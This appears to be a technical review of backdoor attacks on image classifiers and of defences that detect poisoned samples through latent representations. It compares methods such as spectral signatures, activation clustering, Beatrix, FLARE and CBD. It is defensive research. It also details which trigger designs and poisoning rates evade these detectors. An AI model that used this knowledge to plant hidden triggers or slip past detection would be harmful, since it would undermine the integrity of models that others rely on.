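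The discriminant sliced-Wasserstein distance (DSWD) compares whole distributions. For two equally large sets of numbers, the basic Wasserstein distance is the average gap between values when both sets are sorted and paired in order. Latent representations have hundreds of dimensions, so the sliced version projects them onto individual directions and combines the one-dimensional distances. The discriminant version uses directions that the classifier uses to tell classes apart. A DSWD of 0 means the distributions don't differ along those directions, and there is no upper limit.

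The class-specific Davies–Bouldin index (CDBI) compares honest target-class samples with the poisoned samples from one source class at a time. Let S be the average distance of a group's members from the group's centre, and M the distance between the two centres. For target class t and source class p, the index is

(S of honest samples in t + S of poisoned samples from p) / M,

and the CDBI is its average over the source classes. Two groups with a spread of 1 and centres 4 apart score 0.5. If the centres are only 1 apart, they score 2. A high CDBI therefore means more overlap, the reverse of the other two measures.

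Calculating any of these measures requires the trigger or a list of the poisoned samples. The measures show whether there is a difference for a detector to find, and showing that it exists is easier than detecting it.

### Varying triggers compared with fixed ones

Tajalli and colleagues applied these measures to ten attacks on four image datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and Imagenette. Their main experiments used the convolutional network ResNet18, and further tests used VGG16, also convolutional, and the transformer ViT-Small. The table shows results for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 at a 5% poisoning rate, except for DFBA, which poisons no data.

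| Attack | Trigger | ASR | Silhouette | DSWD | CDBI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Fixed patch | 100% | 0.507 | 2.01 | 0.574 |
| Blend | Fixed blended picture | 99.8% | 0.473 | 2.05 | 0.738 |
| WaNet | Warping | 98.5% | 0.382 | 1.83 | 0.641 |
| BppAttack | Colour quantization | 99.8% | 0.500 | 1.91 | 0.640 |
| DFST | Style | 100% | 0.519 | 2.26 | 0.650 |
| Narcissus | Optimised noise, clean labels | 100% | 0.491 | 2.23 | 0.767 |
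| Grond | Optimised noise, clean labels | 92.9% | 0.435 | 1.82 | 0.868 |
| Adap-Patch | Patches, adaptive | 30.1% | 0.254 | 0.77 | 1.29 |
| Adap-Blend | Blended picture, adaptive | 53.9% | 0.231 | 1.15 | 1.66 |
| DFBA | Patch, with edited weights | 100% | – | 15.2 | – |

BppAttack and DFST change different pixels in every image, but their silhouette scores are about the same as a fixed white patch's. At 5% poisoning, BppAttack scored higher than BadNets on each of the other three datasets. Less visible triggers also did not reliably leave weaker traces inside the network. Across 76 combinations of attack, dataset and poisoning rate, the measures of visible change had a correlation of −0.11 with the latent measures, and the confidence interval included zero.

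WaNet seems to be an exception, with a silhouette of 0.382. Tajalli and colleagues explain that its poisoned samples split into subgroups by source class, with warped trucks in one and warped frogs in another. This increases the average distance within the poisoned group and lowers the silhouette, even if every subgroup is far from the clean samples. The CDBI avoids this problem by measuring one source class at a time, and WaNet scores about the same as BppAttack and DFST on it. A detector might do badly here if it looks for only two clusters in the target class rather than allowing for several.

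Poisoned and clean images can be harder to separate at lower poisoning rates. On CIFAR-100, WaNet's silhouette fell from 0.492 at 5% poisoning to 0.217 at 0.3%, and its CDBI rose from 0.409 to 1.54, although the attack still worked on 91.7% of triggered images. BadNets had a silhouette of 0.462 at the same low rate. The 5% figures for CIFAR-100 are also a poor guide to detector performance. With 100 classes, about five in six images in the target class would be poisoned, and many detectors assume that poisoned images are the minority, which the silhouette does not require.

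The adaptive attacks use poisoned samples designed to blend in with the target class. Their low silhouettes in the table are hard to interpret because the attacks mostly failed at the poisoning rate used there. Adap-Patch at a 0.3% poisoning rate is a better test because it succeeded, with an ASR of 92.2%. Its poisoned samples overlapped heavily with clean ones (silhouette 0.05, CDBI 3.42), yet its DSWD was 1.91, the same as BppAttack's in the table. Tajalli and colleagues repeated this attack with new random seeds and target classes. Over 15 runs, its silhouette stayed between 0.02 and 0.20, while the lowest among 28 models with other attacks was 0.37. Its DSWD values overlapped with those of the other models.

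This seems to show in real data that triggered images can share a shift and still be hard to separate from honest ones. The DSWD is close to zero when an attack fails. For example, it was 0.04 for BppAttack on Imagenette at 0.3% poisoning, where the ASR was 1%. The DSWD therefore seems to measure how far the trigger moves images. If it measured their distance from honest target-class images, a failed attack should score high, because its images would still be among their original classes. Adap-Patch moved images about as far as the other attacks did, but to a place where they were hard to pick out.

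Some results also look good for attackers only because the attack failed. On ViT-Small, WaNet had a silhouette of 0.195 and a DSWD of 0.29, far below its figures on ResNet18. But its ASR on ViT-Small was only 22%, so these results do not show whether a working WaNet backdoor would be visible in a transformer. WaNet is also unstable on ResNet18, where its ASR ranged from 63.6% to 99.8% over five training runs that differed only in random seed.

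Small differences in the table don't mean much. The ranking of four attacks by CDBI or DSWD changed considerably between training runs, partly because their values were so close. Tajalli and colleagues calculated the silhouette and CDBI after using t-SNE to reduce the latent representations to two dimensions. t-SNE is designed to keep neighbouring points together but does not preserve distances. On CIFAR-10, the attacks' CDBI rankings on the t-SNE maps and on the original 512-dimensional representations had a correlation of only 0.52. The attacks could therefore be harder or easier for a detector to separate in the full space than the table suggests.

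The ten attacks do not include ISSBA or the input-aware attack, two of the most cited sample-specific attacks. Other experiments provide some evidence on the input-aware attack.

### Switching off a trigger by subtracting one direction

A mean can be calculated even for shifts that have little in common, so finding a "backdoor direction" this way is not by itself evidence that triggered inputs share a shift. A stronger test is to subtract one fixed vector from the latent representations of many triggered images. If this restores their correct labels, the vector must account for the part of each shift that caused the error.

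In *Kill it with FIRE*, Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) ran this test on seven attacks at a 10% poisoning rate. They averaged the latent shifts across 100 pairs of clean and triggered images, then subtracted that average from the latent representations of triggered images at one of five points in the network. The rest of the network then processed the altered representations. The table shows the share of triggered CIFAR-10 images that a PreActResNet18 classified correctly after the subtraction.

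| Attack | Accuracy on clean images | Triggered, no repair | After first layer | After block 1 | After block 2 | After block 3 | After block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.8% | 5.3% | 91.1% | 91.7% | 91.6% | 91.3% | 78.6% |
| Blend | 93.6% | 0.2% | 93.0% | 90.2% | 78.8% | 67.6% | 50.6% |
| BppAttack | 91.0% | 0.4% | 0.7% | 82.7% | 85.7% | 84.3% | 66.6% |
| WaNet | 91.2% | 3.9% | 13.3% | 7.3% | 89.7% | 87.4% | 60.0% |
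| Input-aware | 91.3% | 2.5% | 2.7% | 4.2% | 8.8% | 22.4% | 88.1% |

For each varying trigger, a single vector undoes most of the trigger's effect at one or more points in the network. The fixed triggers share a direction from the first layer on, as expected, since the same pixels change in the same way every time. The varying triggers start out different and converge later, after block 1 for BppAttack, block 2 for WaNet and block 4 for the input-aware attack. Ahlers and colleagues found similar patterns with a deeper network and on German traffic signs, so the depth of convergence seems to depend mainly on the attack.

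The results for WaNet and BppAttack are more convincing evidence of a shared latent feature than those for the input-aware attack. The inequality for the output layer does not require the shifts to agree in the middle of the network, so the classifier learned the agreement found there. The input-aware shifts become interchangeable only near the output, where some sharing is unavoidable. The experiments did not include subtracting a random vector of the same length or the difference between the class means of clean images, either of which would have been a useful control.

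Repair was also less complete for varying triggers, which suggests that part of each shift depends on the image. Across three combinations of dataset and network, subtraction at the best point brought accuracy to within one percentage point of clean accuracy in one of nine tests with WaNet, BppAttack or the input-aware attack, compared with nine of twelve tests with other attacks. The worst result was for the input-aware attack on traffic signs, where accuracy reached 84.1%, compared with 97.5% on clean images.

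The last column is the most relevant to class-level detectors, which usually read that layer. Subtracting one vector there repaired only 60% of WaNet images, compared with almost 90% two blocks earlier. Ahlers and colleagues suggest that later layers discard the content of the original image, leaving less to recover. In the ten-cluster example, if triggered trucks and frogs were all mapped to the same point, subtracting one vector would move them all to another single point, and the model would give them all the same label. Accuracy could then be no higher than about 11%, assuming nine equally common source classes.

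The actual figures of 60% to 88% for the varying triggers show that their images keep some trace of their original classes near the output, which is encouraging for detectors that look for such traces in the target class. However, the traces could be small, because subtracting the mean shift moves the images as a group back to where the nine classes meet, and a slight difference there may be enough to produce the right label.

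Ahlers and colleagues also tested a version for a defender who doesn't know the trigger. It starts with 100 clean images and a stream of inputs that another detector has flagged, and estimates the direction from the difference between the flagged and clean averages. It also compares each flagged image with a blurred and recoloured copy, because such changes tend to weaken a trigger more than the real content. By the tenth flagged CIFAR-10 image, accuracy with PreActResNet18 was 71% for WaNet, 72% for the input-aware attack and 78% for BppAttack. A rough estimate of the shared direction therefore doesn't need many examples, but the method depends on a detector that already works to supply them.

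In their study of alternative triggers, Abad and colleagues ran the opposite test by moving the latent representations of 100 clean CIFAR-10 images along the mean direction of the trigger's shifts. The average probability of the target class rose from 7% to about 90% at 60% of the full distance, and to almost 100% at the full distance. The test used only BadNets. They expect most individual shifts to line up with the mean direction whenever an attack succeeds, but for varying triggers this is still an assumption. Adding a direction is also a weaker test than subtracting one, because moving the representation of a truck image towards those of clean cat images would also raise the probability of "cat".

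### Repair methods that rely on a common direction

Some methods for removing backdoors rely on a common direction without ever seeing the trigger. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, start from essentially the same output-layer condition, leaving out the biases. For each class k, they look for the shortest single vector s_k that would send every image in a clean reference set to that class:

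minimise ½‖s_k‖² subject to (w_k − w_j) · (h(x) + s_k) ≥ 0 for every image x and every other class j.

The problem is convex, so a standard solver can find the best solution. Because a solution normally exists for clean classes too, only its length is informative. Iwahana and colleagues expect the target class to need an unusually short vector, because training on poisoned data moves its boundary closer to the other classes. They convert the lengths to z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations each length is from the average over all classes.

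On CIFAR-10 at a 10% poisoning rate, the target class scored −2.91 for WaNet and −2.92 for the input-aware attack. With ten classes the lowest possible score is −3, so the target class accounted for almost all the variation. It scored −2.35 for BadNets, while the lowest score in a clean model was −1.48. The method also found the target class for Lira, which trains a generator to make faint noise fitted to each image, so varying the trigger did not protect these attacks from detection.

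The cut-off needs adjusting for each dataset. Iwahana and colleagues used −2.0 for CIFAR-10 and −3.5 for Tiny-ImageNet, where one class in a clean model scored −2.45 and would have been a false positive at −2.0. The method also assumes only one target class.

To remove the backdoor, Iwahana and colleagues fine-tune the model to classify clean images correctly even when the target class's vector is added to their latent representations. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate fell from 98.81% to 0.38% for the input-aware attack, from 99.59% to 0.52% for WaNet and from 99.98% to 0.11% for Lira. Clean accuracy dropped by less than 1.5 percentage points for each attack.

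Those results are weaker evidence for a shared shift than they seem. Fine-pruning, which prunes inactive neurons and then fine-tunes the network, does not assume a common direction, yet in the same comparison it cut the ASR to 0.32% for the input-aware attack and 0.79% for WaNet. The z-scores are better evidence, as is a comparison on CIFAR-10 in which the reconstructed vector correlated strongly with the real average shift.

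Amula and colleagues take the direction from each class's mean activation to the mean activation of clean target-class inputs, and fine-tune the model with a penalty on movement in that direction. At a 1% poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 91.01% to 2.68% for the input-aware attack and from 97.60% to 2.36% for WaNet. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced WaNet's ASR to 18.37% but left the input-aware attack's at 84.44%, so the penalty made a large difference against at least the input-aware attack.

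They also tested real variation in the trigger, using photographs of celebrities wearing their own sunglasses. The ASR fell from 86.19% to 4.97%, but accuracy on clean faces dropped from 93.33% to 71.67%. With several designs of face mask, the ASR fell from 99.69% to 3.33% and accuracy from 69.23% to 63.46%.

This method works because the trigger shifts images towards clean images of the target class, so the defender can estimate the direction from clean data alone. None of these five works tested ISSBA, so it is still unknown whether its triggers share anything beyond the unavoidable shift towards the target class.

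### How to measure sharing for a new attack

An evaluator who has the model and can generate triggered inputs could proceed as follows.

1. Measure the ASR on images that the model did not train on, and report it beside every other figure. Tajalli and colleagues checked their conclusions by excluding attacks with an ASR below 60% and then below 80%. For an attack that rarely works, a small latent shift is no evidence of stealth.

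2. Calculate the latent shifts after every block, not just before the output. In the tests by Ahlers and colleagues, a check limited to the early blocks would have missed the input-aware attack, and a check limited to the last would have understated WaNet.

3. Use at least 100 pairs of clean and triggered images from each source class, if the data allows it. One hundred pairs in total were enough to estimate a useful direction in those tests, but splitting them over nine classes would leave about 11 each, and unrelated shifts would then have an alignment ratio of about 0.09 by chance. Averaging over pairs of different images removes this effect.

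4. Report the alignment ratio for each source class as well as for all of them together. If it is high within classes but much lower overall, the trigger has a different effect on each class, and a detector that looks for one common direction may miss it.

5. Make adversarial examples from the same images, aimed at the same target class, and calculate their shifts in the same way. Do this on a clean model too if one is available. If the trigger's shifts agree no more than these do, and point the same way, the agreement may be nothing more than the push towards the target.

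6. Estimate the mean shift on half of the images and subtract it from the triggered versions of the other half. Check whether their true labels return, and compare the result with subtracting a random vector of the same length and with subtracting the difference between clean class means.

7. Compare the triggered images with honest images of the target class, one source class at a time and in the full latent space as well as on a t-SNE map. If they overlap, a class-level detector that reads this layer has little to work with, however high the alignment ratio is.

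## Checking samples against the rest of their class

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't calculate latent shifts, but can still compare each sample with others that have the same label. If the defender has the training set, they can compare all the samples in a class at once. If the model is already in use, they have to compare each new input with clean examples collected earlier. The methods differ mainly in what they assume poisoned samples have in common, and this assumption largely determines which sample-specific attacks they can catch.

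### One direction for the whole class

Spectral signatures, the method of Tran and colleagues, looks for a single direction in which a class varies unusually. It has five steps:

1. Train the network on the suspect data and record the latent representation h_i of every sample with a given label.
2. Subtract the class average h̄ from each one and stack the results as the rows of a matrix.
3. Find the top right singular vector v of this matrix, which is the unit vector along which the centred representations vary most.
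4. Give each sample the outlier score τ_i = ((h_i − h̄) · v)², its squared projection onto v.
5. Remove the samples with the highest scores and retrain from scratch.

The defender has to supply an upper bound on the number of poisoned samples, and the method removes 1.5 times that number from every class, because the defender doesn't know which class is the target. With a bound of 500 on CIFAR-10, it removes 7,500 images. At least 7,000 of these are clean, which is 14% of the clean training set.

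The method works best if all the poisoned samples lie in roughly the same direction from the clean ones. Suppose the clean samples of a class have variance 1 in every direction, and the poisoned samples, 5% of the class, sit 6 units away along one axis. (This is their distance from clean samples of the target class, so it describes separability and not the latent shift.) The variance along that axis is

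1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 6² = 2.71.

The variance stays at 1 along every other axis, so v points along the axis that separates poisoned samples from clean ones. Poisoned samples then score about 33 on average and clean ones about 1, and removing the highest-scoring 7.5% of samples eliminates nearly all the poisoned ones. The guarantee that Tran and colleagues prove requires a distance of about 11 between the two groups' means, so it is quite conservative here.

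Now split the same 5% into ten equal groups, each 6 units away along a different axis. The variance along each of the ten axes is only

1 + 0.005 × 0.995 × 6² ≈ 1.18,

and no direction between the axes does better. With 5,000 samples and 512 dimensions, pure noise would produce a direction with variance of about 1.74 by chance. A true variance of 2.71 stands out against that, but 1.18 does not, even though every poisoned sample is exactly as far from the clean average as before.

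Something like this can happen when poisoned samples keep traces of their source class, as warped trucks and frogs do under WaNet. Real attacks probably fall between the two extremes, and partial agreement between the groups can be enough for detection. If half of the ten groups' squared distance lay in a common direction, the variance in that direction would be 1.86, which should still be detectable.

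The original experiments were close to the easiest case because each attack used a fixed trigger and a single source class, such as cars labelled as cats. Adding those poisoned cars raised the largest singular value for the cat class from 1,017 to 1,884, while the second largest rose only from 892 to 1,031. With a fixed trigger, detection may not be much harder when there are several source classes. *Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) plotted the representations of poisoned traffic signs from two source classes. The two groups partly overlapped and were separate from clean signs of the target class.

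The published tests on varying triggers are less encouraging, but they are only small checks that the creators of ISSBA and WaNet ran on their own attacks. Researchers still use the method. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models of program code, and *SCRUB-FL* uses the projection itself as the score instead of its square. Anyone implementing that version would need to take the projection's absolute value, because the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary.

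### Two groups within a class

Activation clustering makes a different assumption, that a poisoned class consists of two groups. Chen and colleagues compress the last hidden layer's activations with independent component analysis, then apply k-means clustering with k = 2. This looks for the split that minimises the total squared distance from samples to the centre of their own cluster. For clusters of n₁ and n₂ samples with centres c₁ and c₂, that is the same as maximising

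(n₁n₂ / N) × ‖c₁ − c₂‖², where N = n₁ + n₂.

In a class of 5,000 with 250 poisoned samples along one axis, separating the poisoned samples gives 237.5 × 36 = 8,550, while cutting the clean samples in half gives about 3,180, so k-means finds the poisoned samples. With ten axes, separating poisoned samples gives at most about 900, so k-means cuts the class in half instead. It also does this with a single axis if less than about 2% of the class is poisoned. These figures leave out the compression step, but they fit the observation in *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2023) that k-means handles clusters of very unequal size badly.

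Because 2-means splits every class, clean or not, the defender also has to decide whether a split means anything. Chen and colleagues suggest three ways:

- Compare the sizes. They found that clean classes split roughly in half, so a cluster smaller than the largest plausible poisoned share is suspicious.
- Calculate the silhouette score of the split. Without clean data to set a cut-off, they suggest a value between 0.10 and 0.15.
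- Retrain without the cluster and classify its samples with the new model. If more of them go to some other class than to their own label, the cluster is probably poisoned, and that other class is probably the source.

The third method takes the most computation, but it can work even when most samples in a class are poisoned, as long as enough clean ones remain to learn the class. It can't work against clean-label attacks, because the removed samples do belong to the class.

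SCAn, the detector that Tang and colleagues built, also looks for two groups, but uses information from all the classes to do it. It treats a representation as the sum of an identity, which depends on the class, and a variation, such as lighting or pose. In a clean class t,

r = μ_t + ε,

and in a poisoned class each sample has one of two identities,

r = μ₁ + ε or r = μ₂ + ε.

SCAn's main assumption is that ε has the same distribution in every class, including in poisoned samples. SCAn estimates the covariance of ε, S_ε, from clean data. It then splits each class into two groups, recalculating the centres and reassigning the samples until the groups stop changing. A likelihood-ratio test compares the two-group model with a one-group model, and SCAn flags classes whose test statistic is far above the rest.

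Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, show that the test statistic for a poisoned class comes to

L = (n₁n₂ / N) × (μ₁ − μ₂)ᵀ S_ε⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₂).

This is the k-means quantity, except that SCAn measures distance relative to how much images normally vary in each direction. The rescaling can help a lot. If clean images had a variance of 25 along a direction that reflects lighting, the spectral signatures method would use that direction and miss the poisoned axis, which has a variance of 2.71. SCAn would first scale the variance along the lighting direction down to 1.

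Rescaling doesn't solve the ten-axis problem, though. S_ε is already the identity matrix in that example, so rescaling changes nothing. L for the poisoned samples still drops from 8,550 to about 900, which is less than the 3,180 or so produced by halving a clean class. SCAn therefore relies on poisoned samples sharing one centre. Tang and colleagues designed it for triggers that work on a single source class, where a shared centre is more plausible.

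Ma and colleagues also doubt SCAn's other assumptions. About 60% of the features they tested under the input-aware attack did not follow a normal distribution, and they argue that clean and poisoned averages differ less when triggers vary. L also grows with the number of poisoned samples. They cite an estimate by Tang and colleagues that SCAn needs about 50 attack images before it can reliably detect more.

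### Comparing each sample with clean statistics

Beatrix, the detector by Ma and colleagues, learns the normal range of activation patterns for each class, then checks whether each sample's patterns fall inside the range for its predicted label. This method does not require poisoned samples to resemble one another.

The output of a convolutional layer consists of n channels, each with an activation at m positions in the image. Written as an n × m matrix v, it has the Gram matrix

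G = v vᵀ.

Entry (i, j) multiplies the activations of channels i and j at each position and adds up the products, so it is large when both channels are strongly active in the same places. Beatrix also uses higher-order versions,

Gᵖ = (vᵖ (vᵖ)ᵀ)^(1/p),

with powers taken entry by entry, which give strong activations more weight. Detection stopped improving at about the fourth order, so Ma and colleagues used p = 1 to 4 in most tests.

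For each entry, Beatrix calculates the median over clean samples of the class and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance from that median. Values within 10 MADs of the median count as normal and score 0. A value above the upper limit scores (value − limit) / limit, and a matching rule applies below the lower limit. The sample's score is the average over all entries.

Gram matrices contain information about the covariance of activations as well as their mean. If x is a vector of activations with mean μ and covariance S, the expected value of x xᵀ is μμᵀ + S. Triggered samples can therefore differ from clean ones in their Gram matrices even if both groups have the same mean.

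In the ten-axis example, the square of a single activation with mean 0 and variance 1 has a median of about 0.45 and a MAD of about 0.42, so the upper limit is about 4.7. A poisoned sample 6 units along that activation's axis has a squared activation near 36, and this entry adds about 6.7 to the total, whether or not any other poisoned sample is displaced along the same axis. However, the score averages over thousands of entries, so a trigger that disturbs only a few could go unnoticed.

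To decide whether a whole class is poisoned, Beatrix divides it into two groups by these scores and compares the groups with a kernel test, which can detect differences in the shape of two distributions as well as in their averages. If μ_P and μ_Q are the averages of the groups after the kernel maps them into a larger space, the statistic is

‖μ_P − μ_Q‖² − λ_P‖μ_P‖² − λ_Q‖μ_Q‖².

The last two terms are penalties that help when the groups are small or unequal. Beatrix flags a class if its statistic is many median absolute deviations from the median over all classes.

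### More than two groups and more than one layer

Another way to handle poisoned samples that split by source class is to let the clustering algorithm determine the number of clusters, as Guo and colleagues do in CCA-UD. They reduce each class's representations to two dimensions with UMAP, which tries to keep neighbouring points together, and then apply DBSCAN, which defines clusters as dense regions. With their settings, a region needs at least 20 points within a distance of 0.8 to start a cluster. Points that belong to no cluster are immediately counted as poisoned.

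A clean class can also form several clusters, so CCA-UD tests what each cluster's features do. It takes the cluster's average representation and subtracts the average of clean samples from the same class, which gives a vector β. It then adds β to clean samples from all the other classes and measures the misclassification ratio:

MR = share of these samples that the model assigns to the cluster's class after the addition.

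If MR is at least 1 − θ, where θ is a threshold the defender chooses, the whole cluster counts as poisoned. For a clean cluster, β should be small and change few predictions.

This test assumes that the poisoned samples within a cluster share a latent feature strong enough to override the features of other images. Different clusters need not share the same feature, so poisoned trucks and poisoned frogs can have different vectors as long as each group passes. When the poisoned samples come from other classes, β also subtracts features of the clean target class, which pushes predictions away from the target. CCA-UD limits this effect by setting negative activations to zero after adding β.

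If the ten-axis example had 512 equally noisy dimensions instead, two clean samples would typically be 32.0 units apart, and a clean and a poisoned one 32.6, so a sample's neighbours would give almost no indication of whether it was poisoned. CCA-UD, which relies on density clustering, can only do better if real representations vary mainly in far fewer directions. This is likely for a trained classifier but not guaranteed. Guo and colleagues report that CCA-UD was very effective against every attack they tried, including sample-specific ones, and outperformed activation clustering, SCAn and Beatrix. They also found that Beatrix fails when the representation has more than about 9,000 dimensions.

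Hou, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *FLARE*, combine evidence from many layers, because they found that the layer where poisoned samples separate varies with the attack. This agrees with the tests by Ahlers and colleagues, where latent shifts converged at different depths. FLARE works as follows:

1. Pass every activation a through a bell curve, exp(−(a − μ)² / 2σ²) / √(2πσ²), where μ and σ² are the channel's mean and variance as stored in the network's normalisation layer. Very high and very low activations both get values near zero. (The paper prints this formula without the square on a − μ, but low activations would then get high values.)
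2. Keep the smallest value in each channel and join these minima from all hidden layers into one vector per sample.
3. Reduce the vectors with UMAP and cluster the whole training set, not one class at a time.
4. If the larger of the two main clusters is not stable, drop the last hidden layer and try again. Late layers pull the clean classes apart, which can make them look like separate suspicious groups.
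5. Label the more stable of the two main clusters as poisoned.

A cluster's stability here is the difference between the density level where it first appears and the level where it breaks into smaller clusters. Hou and colleagues expect poisoned samples to form the tighter cluster because these samples share trigger-related features. FLARE therefore depends on a shared feature, but that feature can be in any layer and across any number of labels. Because FLARE ignores labels, it isn't strictly a class-level detector.

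### Results on sample-specific attacks

Two comparisons cover the input-aware attack and ISSBA. The first, by Ma and colleagues in 2022, measures detection by class. Recall is the share of target classes that the detector flagged, and precision is the share of flagged classes that were targets. GTSRB is a dataset of German traffic signs with 43 classes.

| Detector | Input-aware, GTSRB: recall / precision | Input-aware, CIFAR-10: recall / precision | ISSBA, ImageNet: recall / precision |
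|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 74% / 6% | 80% / 28% | 90% / 35% |
| SCAn | 44% / 32% | 40% / 57% | 40% / 73% |
| Beatrix | 95% / 87% | 100% / 83% | 85% / 100% |

The input-aware models were trained with triggers on 10% of inputs, and with mismatched triggers and correct labels on another 10%. Going by the GTSRB figures, activation clustering found 32 of 43 target classes but flagged about 500 of 1,806 clean ones. Beatrix found 41 target classes and flagged 6 clean ones. With fixed triggers on the same dataset, activation clustering had a precision of 89% and SCAn 97%, so varying the trigger hurt both of these methods.

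Against ISSBA, activation clustering found 18 of the 20 target classes, one more than Beatrix, but it raised 33 false alarms, while Beatrix raised none.

In a later comparison, Hou and colleagues counted individual samples. The next table shows the share of poisoned samples caught and the share of clean samples wrongly flagged, using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a 10% poisoning rate. Triggered images get the label of the class after their own in the all-to-all version and random labels in the untargeted version.

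| Attack | Version | Activation clustering: caught / false alarms | FLARE: caught / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input-aware | One target class | 99.5% / 0.0% | 100% / 0.0% |
| WaNet | One target class | 90.4% / 0.0% | 98.1% / 0.0% |
| ISSBA | One target class | 99.9% / 0.0% | 99.98% / 0.01% |
| Input-aware | All-to-all | 0.0% / 10.0% | 99.98% / 0.0% |
| WaNet | All-to-all | 0.0% / 10.0% | 95.8% / 0.0% |
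| ISSBA | All-to-all | 0.0% / 10.0% | 99.7% / 0.3% |
| Input-aware | Untargeted | 0.0% / 10.0% | 99.4% / 0.03% |
| WaNet | Untargeted | 0.3% / 9.9% | 80.5% / 0.1% |
| ISSBA | Untargeted | 0.2% / 9.5% | 98.6% / 0.01% |

The two comparisons may be compatible, even though activation clustering looks poor in the first and nearly perfect in the top rows of the second. The clustering can separate poisoned from clean samples in a target class and still raise false alarms in classes without any poison. Hou and colleagues found that it wrongly flagged 7.3% of images in an entirely clean CIFAR-10 training set. The two teams may also have used different rules for judging a split.

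The results in the top rows are also less general than they look. At a 10% poisoning rate, about half of the target class is poisoned. This helps a method that looks for two groups, but it makes which cluster is smaller nearly random. That might explain why activation clustering caught none of the samples poisoned by Blend, a fixed-trigger attack, in the same experiment. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, about 95% of the target class is poisoned. Activation clustering caught 62% of WaNet's poisoned samples there and none of those with a simple BadNets patch, while FLARE caught 94% and 100%, respectively.

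FLARE has the best results here, but the evidence has gaps. Hou and colleagues varied the poisoning rate between 2% and 10% for five attacks, of which only ISSBA was sample-specific, and detection stayed close to 100%. Even at 2%, a sixth of the target class on CIFAR-10 is poisoned, so the tests are weak evidence for how well FLARE works below 1%. Hou and colleagues also left Beatrix, SCAn and spectral signatures out of their comparison, so it doesn't show whether FLARE is better than Beatrix at finding a single target class.

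### Judging inputs as they arrive

Detectors for live inputs usually measure how far each input lies from clean data, which reduces accuracy somewhat. In the example with 512 dimensions and a displacement of 6, a detector that measured each input's position along the right axis would have an AUROC of almost exactly 1. One that measured only the total distance from the clean average would have an AUROC of about 0.78, because random variation in the other 511 directions hides most of the difference. The 0.78 figure is the same whether the poisoned samples share one axis or use ten.

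Triggered inputs are also likely to be rare. Suppose 1 input in 10,000 carries a trigger, and a detector catches 95% of triggered inputs and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. Out of a million inputs:

- 100 carry a trigger, and the detector flags 95 of them.
- 999,900 are clean, and it flags 9,999 of them.

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms (0.94%) are real. For half of them to be real, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.01%.

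Published tests usually use equal numbers of clean and triggered inputs, which hides this problem. On a balanced CIFAR-10 test set, Beatrix caught 99.0% of inputs with an input-aware trigger, and 95.4% of its alarms were real, so it must have wrongly flagged about 4.8% of clean inputs. At those rates, if 1 input in 10,000 were triggered, only about 1 alarm in 480 would be real. For WaNet, Beatrix had an AUROC of 0.979 and caught 89.9% of triggered inputs at a 5% false-positive rate.

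Some detectors come with a guaranteed limit on false alarms. Xian, Wang and colleagues, in *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses*, describe one called CBD, published in 2023. The defender scores n clean validation samples and sets the threshold λ so that the share of them scoring at or below λ is

1 − α + √(ln(2/δ) / 2n).

The false-positive rate on new clean inputs is then at most α, with probability at least 1 − δ. This holds for any score whose values are continuous and independent across samples, whatever the trigger, as long as new clean inputs come from the same distribution as the validation samples.

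The guarantee only applies if α is larger than the square-root term. With the default of 1,000 validation samples and δ = 0.05, that term is 4.3%, which is far too high for rare triggers. A guarantee of 1% would take about 18,400 samples, and 0.01% would take about 184 million.

These numbers are so large because the formula covers all thresholds at once. For smaller α, CBD sets the threshold at the highest clean score, and a direct calculation then gives a much tighter limit. With n clean samples, the chance that the false-positive rate exceeds α is (1 − α)ⁿ, so 1,000 samples are enough for a limit of 0.3% with 95% confidence, and about 30,000 for 0.01%. However, a single unusual clean sample can raise the threshold and let triggered inputs through.

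No such guarantee exists for the detection rate, which depends on the unknown trigger. For its score, CBD uses the squared Mahalanobis distance,

s(x) = (h(x) − μ)ᵀ M⁻¹ (h(x) − μ),

where μ is the average clean representation and M is a version of the clean covariance matrix, adjusted so that its inverse is stable. Both come from all classes together, so the score isn't class-level. Xian and colleagues prove that a related score is optimal for a linear classifier, normally distributed data and a trigger that adds the same vector to every input. The last condition excludes sample-specific triggers, so for those the case for the score rests on experiments.

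The AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 1.00 for the input-aware attack, 0.97 for ISSBA and 0.93 for WaNet. On GTSRB it was 0.99 for all three. If clean and triggered scores followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.93 would catch only about 40% of triggered inputs at a 1% false-positive rate and about 5% at a 0.01% rate.

### Choosing the reference data, layer and threshold

| Method | Clean reference data | Layer | What the defender sets |
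|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | None | A late layer | Upper bound on poisoned samples |
| Activation clustering | None, though it helps to set the cut-off | Last hidden layer | Largest plausible poisoned share, or a silhouette cut-off |
| SCAn | Tested with 1% to 10% of the size of the training set | Last hidden layer | Cut-off for how unusual a class must be |
| Beatrix | 30 images per class in the main tests | One layer with several channels | Percentile of clean scores |
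| CCA-UD | A small set from every class | One layer | Density settings and θ |
| FLARE | None | All hidden layers except some of the last | Stability threshold |
| CBD | 1,000 samples by default | Last hidden layer | False-positive limit α and confidence 1 − δ |

Reference data has to be clean, which is hard to check when triggers are invisible. With 30 reference images per class, Beatrix still identified the target class when up to five of them were poisoned. In another test, it needed only eight clean images per class. Methods without reference data avoid this problem but have to make other assumptions, such as that poisoned samples are a minority or form the tighter cluster.

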